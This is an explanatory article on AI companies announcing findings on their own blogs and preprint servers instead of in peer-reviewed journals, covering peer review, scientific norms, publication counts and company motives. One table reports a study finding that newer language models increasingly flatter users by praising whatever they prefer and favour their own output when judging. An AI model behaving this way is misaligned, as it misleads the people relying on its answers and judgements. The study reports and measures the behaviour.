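# AI companies publishing findings on blogs instead of in journals, and what this does to scientific norms

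## What does publishing in a journal do for a finding?

Scientists have traditionally published their findings in journals, whose editors ask other experts to assess a paper before publishing it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now often announce mathematical proofs, biological discoveries, test scores and safety results on their own websites instead, sometimes without a full paper. How much this matters depends on what a journal adds, which differs a good deal between fields.

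Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published one finding first on its blog and later in a journal. *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics*, posted on 25 July 2024, presented AlphaProof, a system that writes mathematical proofs. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it had solved four of the six problems in an international competition for school students, a silver-medal score. The journal Nature published the paper on AlphaProof's methods on 12 November 2025, more than fifteen months later. The journal's press summary (Nature Asia, 2025) gives the same score and adds that the researchers see limits in how the system handles other kinds of hard problems.

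According to the New England Journal of Medicine's *Publication Process*, an associate editor reads each paper first. If that editor wants to decline it without review, a deputy editor gives a second opinion and can overrule the decision. Papers that aren't declined go to at least two outside experts, who send written reports, usually within one to two weeks. This step is peer review, in which independent experts assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. The researchers then revise the paper. According to a joint editorial from four orthopaedic journals (Leopold, Haddad and colleagues, 2019, *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research, The Bone & Joint Journal*), a typical article draws dozens of comments from reviewers and another 80 to 100 queries from editors.

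Publishing on a company website takes fewer steps than publishing in a journal. Staff write the post, and the company decides what it includes and when it appears. The company may ask outside experts to look at the work first, but it chooses them and doesn't need anyone else's approval to publish.

### The four jobs of publication

Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, divide scientific communication into four functions. Registration records who found something and when. Certification is the scientific community's judgement that a claim deserves a place in the literature. Awareness means getting the finding to the people who need it, and archiving means keeping it available for later readers.

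Certification means less than outsiders often assume. Roosendaal and colleagues follow the philosopher Karl Popper in treating a certified statement as one that is worth criticising further and may still turn out to be false. They also borrow a description of peer review as a negotiation over how large a claim the authors may make. A larger claim gives the article higher standing and makes the bargaining harder.

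The internet has made journals less necessary for the other three jobs. In *Background*, the mathematics publisher MSP lists spreading results, recording priority and archiving as "legacy functions" that are now easy to achieve by other means. *Online Archives for Peer-Reviewed Journal Publications*, a paper in the University of Southampton's repository, goes further and argues that online journals need to provide only peer review, while authors archive their own work.

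Roosendaal and colleagues thought it evident that authors should not pick their own reviewers. They also ruled out the author's employer, and concluded that certification needs a partner independent of both. The employers they had in mind were universities, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a company that sells the system its researchers are describing. They also considered letting readers judge a work after it appears, which is now called post-publication review. They doubted this would work well, because there would be more weak publications and authors might not risk open rejection.

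Publishing can also place specific obligations on the author. Alberts (2004), in *Introductory Remarks* to a symposium on electronic publishing, counted these obligations among publishing's important functions. Many journals, for instance, require authors to declare financial interests or share data. A company that publishes its own work has only the duties it chooses and any that the law imposes.

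The table sets out how the common forms of publication perform the four jobs.

| Form | What it is | Records who was first | Certifies quality | Spreads the result | Preserves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal paper | A paper that a journal's editors accept, normally after peer review | Yes | Yes, before publication | Yes, though sometimes behind a paywall | Yes |
| Conference paper | A paper that reviewers accept for a scientific meeting and its proceedings | Yes | Yes, before the meeting | Yes | Yes, in the proceedings |
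| Preprint | A full paper on a public server such as arXiv or bioRxiv, before or without peer review | Yes, the server dates it | No | Yes, free and fast | Yes, on the server |
| Technical report | A paper-like document that a company publishes itself, with no outside editor | By the company's own date | No | Yes | As long as the company hosts it |
| System card | A company's document on a model's abilities, tests and risks, published with the model | By the company's own date | No | Yes | As long as the company hosts it |
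| Company blog post | An announcement on a company's website, with or without a paper | By the company's own date | No | Yes, often to the widest public | As long as the company hosts it |

A journal also keeps a version of record, the fixed, citable text to which editors formally attach corrections and retractions. In practice, forms of publication overlap. A company may publish a blog post and a technical report on the same day and also put the report on a preprint server, which independently records the date and keeps a copy outside the company's website.

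### Why computer science is different

In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, important work commonly appears outside journals. Researchers send their best papers to yearly conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Reviewers for these conferences read full papers, whereas medical conferences usually choose speakers based on short abstracts. Fixed deadlines give authors an answer within months, which suits a field where methods go out of date quickly. Readers who doubt a result can also often run the code, if the authors have released it. Many researchers also post a preprint without waiting for the reviewers. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in a preprint in June 2017 and published it as a conference paper that December. They did not publish it as a journal article.

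Physicists and mathematicians have used preprint servers for many years too. Medicine has been slower to adopt them, and in 2019 Leopold and colleagues announced that their four journals would refuse clinical studies already posted as preprints. They argued that patients may act on a claim that reviewers would have removed, and that the public cannot easily tell a draft from a finished article. They also argued that busy doctors have little reason to comment on drafts. Only 10% of papers on one established biomedical server had received a comment, or about 25% according to later unpublished figures. For most diagnoses, they wrote, a delay of a few months rarely matters, and journals have a fast track for urgent findings.

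The editorial also lists what supporters of preprints hope to gain, including speed, early feedback and freedom from paywalls. Its ban covered only research on human subjects or their medical records, not laboratory studies. So the lack of a journal publication is a serious criticism of a claim about a treatment, because the field's usual check has not taken place, but a weak criticism of a new training method, where it is better to ask whether a conference has accepted it. A blog post with no paper behind it falls short of computer science's norms too, since even an unreviewed preprint normally describes the method.

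### Merton's norms

Journals are one way to uphold the norms of science. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of these norms in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which described four that scientists feel bound by and blame one another for breaking.

Merton called one of these norms "communism", meaning that findings belong to the whole scientific community. The discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem, which is why scientists quarrel so much over who was first. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished. Later writers admired his talent but thought him selfish. Merton also saw a conflict between this norm and business, since a patent lets its owner keep others from using an invention.

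Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by "preestablished impersonal criteria", so a famous laboratory's result should face the same tests as an unknown student's. Organised scepticism means they should suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence and the logic.

Merton thought scientists behaved disinterestedly because fellow experts could check their work and punish false claims, not because scientists were unusually honest or unselfish. He warned that this control weakens when scientists deal mainly with laypeople, who often cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one. A company is in a similar position when its announcement reaches customers, investors and reporters before it reaches other specialists.

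Scientists have never fully lived up to these norms, and later sociologists described counternorms, such as secrecy and strong attachment to one's own theory, that also guide research. Merton partly answered this objection by noting that when scholars in the First World War accused their enemies of nationalist bias, the accusation made sense only because both sides accepted universalism as the standard. None of the four norms requires a journal. A blog post with complete methods and data can serve openness better than a paywalled article whose authors withhold their code.

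### Telling the press first

Complaints about companies publicising science before specialists can examine it long predate the current AI boom. In a 1980 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Spyros Andreopoulos, a public affairs officer at Stanford's medical school, criticised the publicity of young biotechnology companies such as Biogen and Genentech. "Science by press conference" became the usual name for the practice.

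The best-known case came from the University of Utah, where the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told reporters on 23 March 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a jar at room temperature. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, from December of that year, recounts what followed. The chemists had sent a paper to a specialist journal on 11 March, but most laboratories had only fragments of it. Some researchers worked out the size of the apparatus from newspaper photographs, and a group at Caltech guessed one ingredient of the liquid wrong. The chemists had also sent a shorter version to Nature, but when its editor asked for more details, they replied that they were too busy and withdrew it. Fleischmann disputed this and claimed that they had supplied 19 new pages, according to Time's *Fusion Illusion*.

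Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024) reports that university administrators held the press conference before the paper appeared in order to protect patent claims. Priority was another motive, because Pons and Fleischmann had a rival, the physicist Steven Jones at nearby Brigham Young University. They had agreed to send their manuscripts to Nature together with his on 24 March, but they went public the day before.

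Other groups rushed to announce confirmations. The Georgia Institute of Technology reported neutrons, a sign of fusion, then retracted the claim because its detector was faulty. Engineering & Science (1994), Caltech's magazine, says the affair effectively ended at a physics meeting on 1 May, five weeks after it began. That November, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a government panel's report, called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive". The chemists had reported a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat output would require. The panel estimated that American laboratories had spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments. Physics Today's *Cold fusion gets chilly encore* (2005) reported that a second government review in 2004 found the claims no more convincing.

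A journal might well not have stopped the error. The specialist journal published the chemists' paper, which Time described as too sketchy to be of much help. Missing details delayed the checking, and measurements in other laboratories settled the matter.

Medical editors already had a rule against early publicity. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, said the journal would rarely publish research that had already appeared in the media or been submitted to another journal. A later editor, Relman (1981), defended the policy in *The Ingelfinger Rule* as a way to discourage reports in the popular press before journal publication. Many other medical journals adopted it. According to Altman (1996), in *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review*, critics say the rule restricts the free flow of information, and supporters reply that early information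 may be wrong because no reviewer has checked it.

Editors have since relaxed the rule. The New England Journal of Medicine now accepts papers already posted on a nonprofit preprint server, according to Sherpa Romeo's *New England Journal of Medicine* (2010), a directory entry last updated in 2024. Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, allows authors to discuss unpublished work on preprint servers and their own blogs. According to its *Information for authors*, it still strongly discourages them from seeking media coverage before the final version is out. A company can therefore announce a result on its blog and publish it in Nature afterwards, as Google DeepMind did.

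### Lean and formalisation

A mathematical proof is easier to check from a distance than a jar of warm water, because the whole of the evidence is on the page. Lean is a language in which a computer does the checking. Take a toy theorem: the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper, one number is 2m and the other 2n, so the sum is 2(m + n). In Lean the same theorem looks like this:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m)
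    (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) : ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The first two lines state the theorem, the next two extract m and n, and the last gives m + n as the number k and calls a routine for simple arithmetic to confirm that it works. If the author had given m + n + 1 instead, Lean would have reported an error. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks the finished proof, so a reader doesn't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote it.

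Formalisation means rewriting a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean. It can take a great deal of effort, because mathematicians leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and Lean accepts no gaps. Somebody also has to translate the theorem's statement, and Lean cannot check whether the translation matches what the mathematician meant. If the toy theorem lacked its last 2 and read "∃ k, a + b = k", Lean would accept a proof of it, since every sum equals some number, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and judge whether the theorem is new or worth having.

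## How much do AI companies publish, and where?

Most highly valued AI startups contribute little or nothing to the scientific literature. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine who studies how reliable published research is, measured the startups' output with several colleagues in *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026. *Science* covered the study the same month.

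### The AI unicorns

Ioannidis and colleagues looked for papers whose first or corresponding author worked at one of 317 AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion). The first author has usually done most of the work, and the corresponding author handles questions about it, so this method picks out research that a company led.

A study of 317 AI companies found 2,077 publications, made up of 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. That averages six or seven per company, but more than half of the companies had published nothing. The top 5%, about 16 companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Together, the companies produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

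Researchers produced about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, so even a thousandth of the field would be about 260 papers. A company's valuation is also a poor guide to how much research it does, because many startups build products on models that other companies trained. A firm that sells software to call centres, for example, may have no findings to publish.

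Ioannidis and colleagues left out Google, Meta and other large companies, and did not count blog posts or technical reports. A company that had moved its findings to its own website would therefore look the same as one that had stopped doing research. For example, OpenAI released its paper on GPT-2, a 2019 forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on its own website and never put it on arXiv or took it to a conference. Other researchers have cited it thousands of times. A cumulative total and a single year's share also cannot show whether the startups publish less than they used to.

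### Theranos and "stealth research"

Ioannidis had made a similar complaint about the medical company Theranos a decade earlier. Theranos claimed its machine could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2014, according to Salon's *Why “stealth research” is the bane of scientific inquiry* (2022). In February 2015 Ioannidis pointed out in the Journal of the American Medical Association that newspapers and business magazines had covered the technology extensively, but the peer-reviewed biomedical literature contained nothing on it. He called such work "stealth research".

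That October the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran only a small fraction of its tests on the machine. In January 2022 a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Later that year a Salon commentary applied Ioannidis's criticism to AI researchers who keep their work opaque.

Ioannidis also led a larger study of health startups, published in 2019. MedCity News reported that it covered 18 current unicorns, in areas such as digital health and personal genomics, and 29 former ones, mostly in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. The current unicorns had published 425 papers, but only 34 were highly cited. The former unicorns had published 413, of which 47 were highly cited. The current unicorns averaged about 24 papers each, several times the average for the AI companies, although the two studies may have used different rules about authors.

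Ioannidis told MedCity News that companies can have legitimate reasons for a publication record that lags behind their valuation. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers also didn't want startups to spend too many resources on papers. But they argued that a company whose products will affect patients' health should not rely on marketing alone, and that showing confidential data to investors or regulators cannot replace open scrutiny by other scientists. One of their examples was Intarcia Therapeutics, the most valuable startup in the study at $5.5 billion, which had published six papers on one product, none with more than 50 citations.

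The comparison with Theranos fits some AI claims better than others. Theranos kept its blood analyser to itself, so patients and doctors had no easy way to test it. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot questions, but users cannot see what data the company trained it on or how it behaved in the company's private safety tests.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The large technology companies publish on a different scale from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted company papers for its *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, which covered 691 companies in December 2024. The table combines figures from the tracker with those from ETO's pages *OpenAI* and *Anthropic*. The figures cover slightly different periods, and OpenAI and Anthropic are younger than the large companies.

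| Company | AI papers over roughly ten years |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | 11,213 |
| Microsoft | 10,706 |
| IBM | 7,978 |
| Amazon | 4,026 |
| Meta | 3,032 |
| OpenAI | 166 |
| Anthropic | 9 |

These figures are only good for orders of magnitude. ETO's *Documentation* explains that the project links papers to companies through authors' stated affiliations and gives every company on a joint paper full credit. This gives higher counts than including only papers that a company led, but it can still miss many papers. The figure for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers the years up to 2024 and is clearly too low, since its staff posted about ten papers on arXiv in 2022 alone. ETO also warned that its publication data lag, and it retired the tracker in May 2026.

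Many of the large companies' papers go through peer review. According to ETO's *Alphabet (including Google)*, an older page in the same tracker, Alphabet's researchers released 9,420 AI papers between 2013 and 2023. Leading AI conferences accepted 4,194 of them, or about 45%. The peer-reviewed share may be higher, because other papers may have gone to journals or smaller conferences. Google (2025) announced more than 175 accepted papers at that year's NeurIPS conference, more than ETO found for OpenAI over a decade.

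Other researchers also cite this work heavily. In another ETO dataset, which covers English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024, Meta's articles averaged 112 citations each and Microsoft's 105, compared with 34 for all American AI articles.

"Negligible participation" therefore fairly describes most AI startups, but not the industry as a whole. According to Stanford HAI, industry accounted for 11.5% of 2024 AI publications with a known author affiliation, and for about a quarter of those from the United States. Universities produced 68% of the worldwide total.

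### Are companies publishing less than before?

The available counts don't show a general fall in publishing by AI companies. *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* (Page and Heston, 2020) covers Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft from 2013 to 2019. Their rate of AI publication stayed roughly constant, even as they advertised several times as many jobs for researchers with machine learning skills. ETO estimates that Alphabet's publication output grew by about 21% a year between 2018 and 2021.

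*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examines the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025. A language model sorted the papers by the authors' employers, and 93 of the 100 decisions checked by hand were correct.

| Authors' employers | Papers in 2021 | Share | Papers in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and other academic institutions only | 5,241 | 42% | 18,335 | 41% |
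| Companies only | 729 | 6% | 2,594 | 6% |
| Both | 2,528 | 20% | 7,441 | 17% |
| Unknown | 4,021 | 32% | 16,462 | 37% |

Companies wrote more than three times as many preprints on their own in 2025 as in 2021, but so did everyone else, so the companies' share barely moved. The share of joint papers seems to have fallen, but much of this may come from missing information, because the share of papers whose authors' employers are unknown rose at the same time.

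Maganur and Kejriwal tried to correct for this by reading 50 of the unknown papers from each year and dividing up the rest in the same proportions. After this adjustment, company-only papers grew about 3.5-fold over the period and joint papers about 3.7-fold, compared with 3.6-fold for the whole category. The correction is rough, because only three to seven of the 50 papers sampled each year came from companies alone, but it shows no sign that companies as a group are leaving arXiv.

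In 2025, joint papers outnumbered company-only papers by almost three to one. In their count of AI unicorns' papers, Ioannidis and colleagues included a joint paper only if its first or corresponding author worked at the startup, so they missed work in which company scientists had a smaller part.

There is better evidence of a decline among the most influential papers. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, and the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This count excludes papers that companies wrote with universities, which is how Google could have authors on seven of the 2024 papers when the industry count was six. Rankings for recent years can also change as citations build up. Even so, the drop is large, and it came as companies were coming to dominate the development of leading models. The research group Epoch AI lists 95 notable models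 from 2025, of which companies made 87 on their own and universities made one.

Companies can also publish as many papers as before while disclosing less in them. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without the training code, and several of the largest companies no longer disclose how large their models are or how much data they trained them on. The Information reported in June 2026 that the companies building the most capable models were moving to cut back on the research they publish. A count of papers cannot show whether they have done so, because a company could withhold the methods behind its main product and still send a hundred papers on other subjects to NeurIPS.

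### Preprints are normal in computing

A company that posts a preprint is doing what most of the field does. Stanford HAI found about 124,000 AI publications from 2024 in journals, 62,000 at conferences and 62,500 in repositories such as arXiv. Some of the repository papers will since have appeared in a journal or at a conference.

For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people about posting preprints. All worked on AI or human-computer interaction, and nearly all were academics. Five posted every paper they wrote, and two had never posted one. Nine described posting preprints as a norm of their community, and one of these had picked it up from her supervisor without ever discussing it. In biotechnology, by contrast, one interviewee's former supervisor had not let her post her master's thesis.

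Researchers have also begun to post papers earlier. One interviewee, who works on language processing, used to wait until a conference had accepted a paper before posting it. The field's main conference then dropped its rule against authors posting or tweeting about their work around the time they submitted it. The same researcher put his three-page policy briefs on arXiv and his own blog because he found that conferences had no place for them, so companies are not the only ones that publish on blogs.

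Ten of the interviewees complained of poor quality control on preprint servers, and one, a professor with more than 30 years' experience, said there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv". Five regretted that hiring and grant committees often give no credit for preprints. Most interviewees thought neither preprints nor reviewed papers were better by default.

Fifteen interviews can help explain a custom, but they can't show how common it is. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue. The estimate covers preprints posted between 2008 and 2017, before the current surge in AI papers.

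The startups' record looks fairly ordinary compared with that estimate. Two-thirds of the publications that Ioannidis and colleagues found were peer-reviewed. The two figures measure slightly different things, since many reviewed papers never had a preprint and some of the startups' newer preprints may still be awaiting a decision. AI startups stand out because few of them publish papers of any kind. The large companies differ from universities mainly in what they announce outside the research literature.

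### From company journals to company blogs

Companies published their own research journals long before the internet. The telephone company AT&T started the Bell System Technical Journal in 1922, and IBM started its own journal in 1957. In 1948, the Bell journal published Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. Company staff edited the journal, so the paper did not need an outside editor's approval. It was still a full paper with its mathematics laid out, and libraries bought and kept the journal.

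Today's company research sites owe more to Distill, an online journal that researchers at Google and elsewhere launched in 2017. It published machine learning articles with interactive diagrams, which a printed page or a PDF cannot hold, and sent them to outside reviewers. In July 2021 its volunteer editors announced a one-year break that they said might become indefinite. They were burned out, and they had become less sure that a journal made sense when authors could publish such articles themselves. They had spent much of their effort coaching authors, which they found hard to combine with judging the same people's work.

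Anthropic opened its Transformer Circuits Thread that December. The site carries the company's research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Chris Olah, one of Distill's founders, had co-founded Anthropic and led this research. The team wrote on the site that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill, but the journal was on hiatus, so it would make its own website.

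The Thread publishes work by Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators, and it has no independent editor. As a partial substitute, the team has invited outside researchers to comment on some articles before publication and printed their remarks below the text. The remarks on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) include an account of one attempt to reproduce some of the results. Readers could see these comments, which most journals don't allow, but Anthropic chose the commenters, and they had no power to reject the paper. The site also carries short updates on unfinished work, which the team asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

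Anthropic's alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, adopted the idea of informal updates for their own blog. They post notes and early findings there that they think don't justify a full publication. In December 2025 OpenAI began a similar alignment blog, with shorter and more frequent technical posts than on its main website. Each company's staff decide what is ready to publish. Few journals would want a two-page note on a failed experiment, so the blogs don't compete with journals for most of this material. Without a blog, it would probably stay inside the company.

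Major results now appear on company websites too. Companies usually publish a new model's benchmark scores in the post announcing it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have announced mathematical results on their own sites. OpenAI has also started a separate science blog.

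## Why do the companies choose blogs and preprints?

AI companies seldom explain in general terms why they skip journals. Their staff have defended particular decisions, usually by citing speed, safety or the public's interest in new knowledge. Outsiders more often suspect that companies want to stay ahead of competitors or win publicity. A company can have several of these motives at once, and they favour different kinds of publication. A company in a hurry can post a full preprint, while one that wants to protect a method has reason to omit it wherever it publishes.

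### Speed

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, argues that startups move much faster than universities and that peer review can take months or years. Many companies therefore announce their models in blog posts and technical reports, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article about Ioannidis and colleagues' study of AI unicorns.

Journals are slow by this industry's standards. *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013) found that the average time from submission to publication ranged from nine months in chemistry to 18 months in business and economics. Conferences are quicker, but Anthropic released Claude 4 and OpenAI released GPT-5 between the time NeurIPS took submissions in May 2025 and the time it announced its decisions that September. A paper's comparison with the best available model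 could go out of date during review. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that a week after a researcher publishes a result, someone else may release a system that beats or invalidates it.

This is a good reason not to wait for a journal, but it doesn't explain why a company would prefer its own website to a preprint server. arXiv usually posts a paper within a few working days, and journals such as Nature accept work that has already appeared there. Publishing on its own website lets the company control the time of release, the layout and how much of the method to include.

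### The shelf life of findings about AI

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how quickly research on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, goes out of date. The two Stanford researchers retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. The original papers dated from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Губайловский's Russian news article on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

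For each finding, Queen and Zou repeated the original set-up on the newer models and fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with release date. They then scored the effect in September 2026 against the original one, with 1 meaning it was as strong as in the paper and 0 meaning it had gone. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. For example, if a paper had reported that models abandoned a correct answer in 50% of cases when a user objected, the finding would expire once the trend fell to 10%, even if a few models still did so much more often.

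| Result by September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, missing facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, preferring longer answers when judging |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own output when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

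Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had weakened substantially or no longer held. Those that no longer held had lasted about 16 months on average, Губайловский reports, but this varied widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the behavior, while a stereotyped description of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

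One outdated finding appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Scientific Reports. Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT in 2023 to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Their result was accurate for the model they tested, which OpenAI has since replaced. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did.

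Queen and Zou's results suggest that claims about current models often hold only briefly, wherever they are published. That supports fast publication for this kind of research. If an effect lasts 16 months and a journal takes a year to print the paper, the finding will describe the models its readers use for only a few months. The results give no reason to think that quickly published work is less durable, because Queen and Zou did not compare findings from blogs with findings from journals.

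Turner (2026) draws the same conclusion in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about Queen and Zou's study. He advises researchers to post a preprint before peer review, and perhaps to skip review for results that would be out of date by the first request for revisions. Queen and Zou had put their own study online as an interactive web page. Turner contrasts it with an April 2026 paper in PLOS One, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The paper tested only GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

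The journal caused only a small part of that delay. Turner notes that it received the manuscript in December 2025, when GPT-4o was already more than a year and a half old. It published the paper about four months later. A preprint would have reached readers sooner but would still have described an old model. The authors acknowledged this limitation, but a reader who saw only the general claim about AI could easily miss it.

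Researchers can also respond by choosing more durable questions. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024), a review of the use of language models in cognitive science, asked whether conclusions about one model become obsolete when its successor arrives, and suggested giving priority to research whose results would last more than a few months. Queen and Zou found that models' preferences and judgements changed less than their failures at particular tasks, so research on preferences and judgements may stay relevant for longer.

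Many company findings, such as mathematical proofs and biological discoveries, don't become outdated when a new model is released. Companies may still want to publish these results quickly, to establish that they were first or to let others build on them, but they can't argue that the results would be out of date by the time a journal printed them.

### Competition

Patents protect AI companies poorly, which gives them less reason to publish. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, compared them with drug companies in *Science*'s July 2026 coverage of the unicorn study. A drug company can publish a discovery and rely on a patent to protect it, but an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance, according to 许's account of the comments. A rival can use a published training method on private servers, where the inventor has no easy way to detect it. American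 law is also unfavourable to many software patents. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable.

Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, gave Google's 2017 transformer paper as the classic example of the risk of publishing. Google patented parts of the design, but Abdalla said nobody pays the company for it. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot. Google also benefited from publishing, because outside researchers improved the design and Google uses transformers throughout its products. Still, a manager would have reason to hesitate before publishing the next advance of that size.

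Google never published the transformer in a journal, and that did nothing to protect it. Weak patents give a company a reason to keep a method secret, but they explain a preference for blogs only when the post announces a result without saying how the company achieved it, since reviewers would normally ask for that information.

Google has since made it harder for its staff to publish. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who had long led the company's AI research, had told colleagues they would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was vetting papers more strictly and delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper under the new rules. A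 current employee said the company had stopped research showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than its competitors. Google DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field.

Most of the Financial Times' sources were anonymous, but they had worked under the rules they described, so their account is better evidence of a competitive motive than an outsider's guess. It also counts against speed as a general explanation, because a six-month wait delays a preprint or a blog post as much as a journal article. Companies appear to announce results quickly but delay papers that would help a rival.

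The companies also have commercial reasons to keep publishing. Scientists build careers on public work, and a former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish can destroy a career. A company that banned papers would find it harder to hire. This pressure is weaker at some companies than at others. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight of them had five or more papers in Ioannidis and colleagues' count, according to 许.

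### Safety

In its April 2018 charter, written before it had a commercial product, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing in the future", but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

The first big test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 on its blog. The model could continue a passage of text in plausible prose. The company released a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

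Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own copy of the full model in August 2019, after training it with about $50,000 worth of computing. The staged release gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. But it could not have kept the technology from a determined group for much longer, because the paper explained the method well enough to copy.

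OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023, but the technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The report cited the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, although he expected safety to matter more later. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past.

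A company that withheld information mainly for safety would be most secretive about methods that give models dangerous abilities and most open about the flaws it found in its models. OpenAI partly fit that description in 2023, when it published a long system card on GPT-4's risks alongside the report. Google allegedly did the opposite by blocking unflattering comparisons of Gemini's safety. Nobody outside Google can confirm what happened to that research, but keeping it private would have protected Gemini's reputation more than the public.

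Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI research can speed the arrival of models with serious social and safety problems whether companies publish it freely or keep it secret, 许 reports. Publishing a method helps rivals and sometimes criminals, while keeping it secret still helps the company that invented it and gives outsiders less chance to notice the dangers. If Pierson is right, a company's decision to publish or withhold is weak evidence of how careful it is. Which information the company withholds, and whether it also slows its own work, matter more.

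### Overloaded reviewers

The main AI conferences now receive more papers than their reviewers can easily handle. NeurIPS had 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and accepted about a quarter of them. It recruited about 20,500 reviewers, roughly one for each paper, but every paper needs several reviews. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its January 2026 meeting, and ICLR received about 19,500 for its meeting that April.

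Some reviewers have responded by having chatbots write their reviews. Nature reported in November 2025 that Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2024), a critique of the field's methods, lists overloaded reviewing among the conditions that could lead to more papers with strong claims and poor experiments.

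Acceptance means less when reviewers are tired or absent, so authors have less reason to seek it. However, the large companies still publish at the conferences, and Google had a long list of papers at the same NeurIPS meeting. Reviewer overload also does little to explain why companies avoid journals in mathematics or biology, because those journals recruit their reviewers separately.

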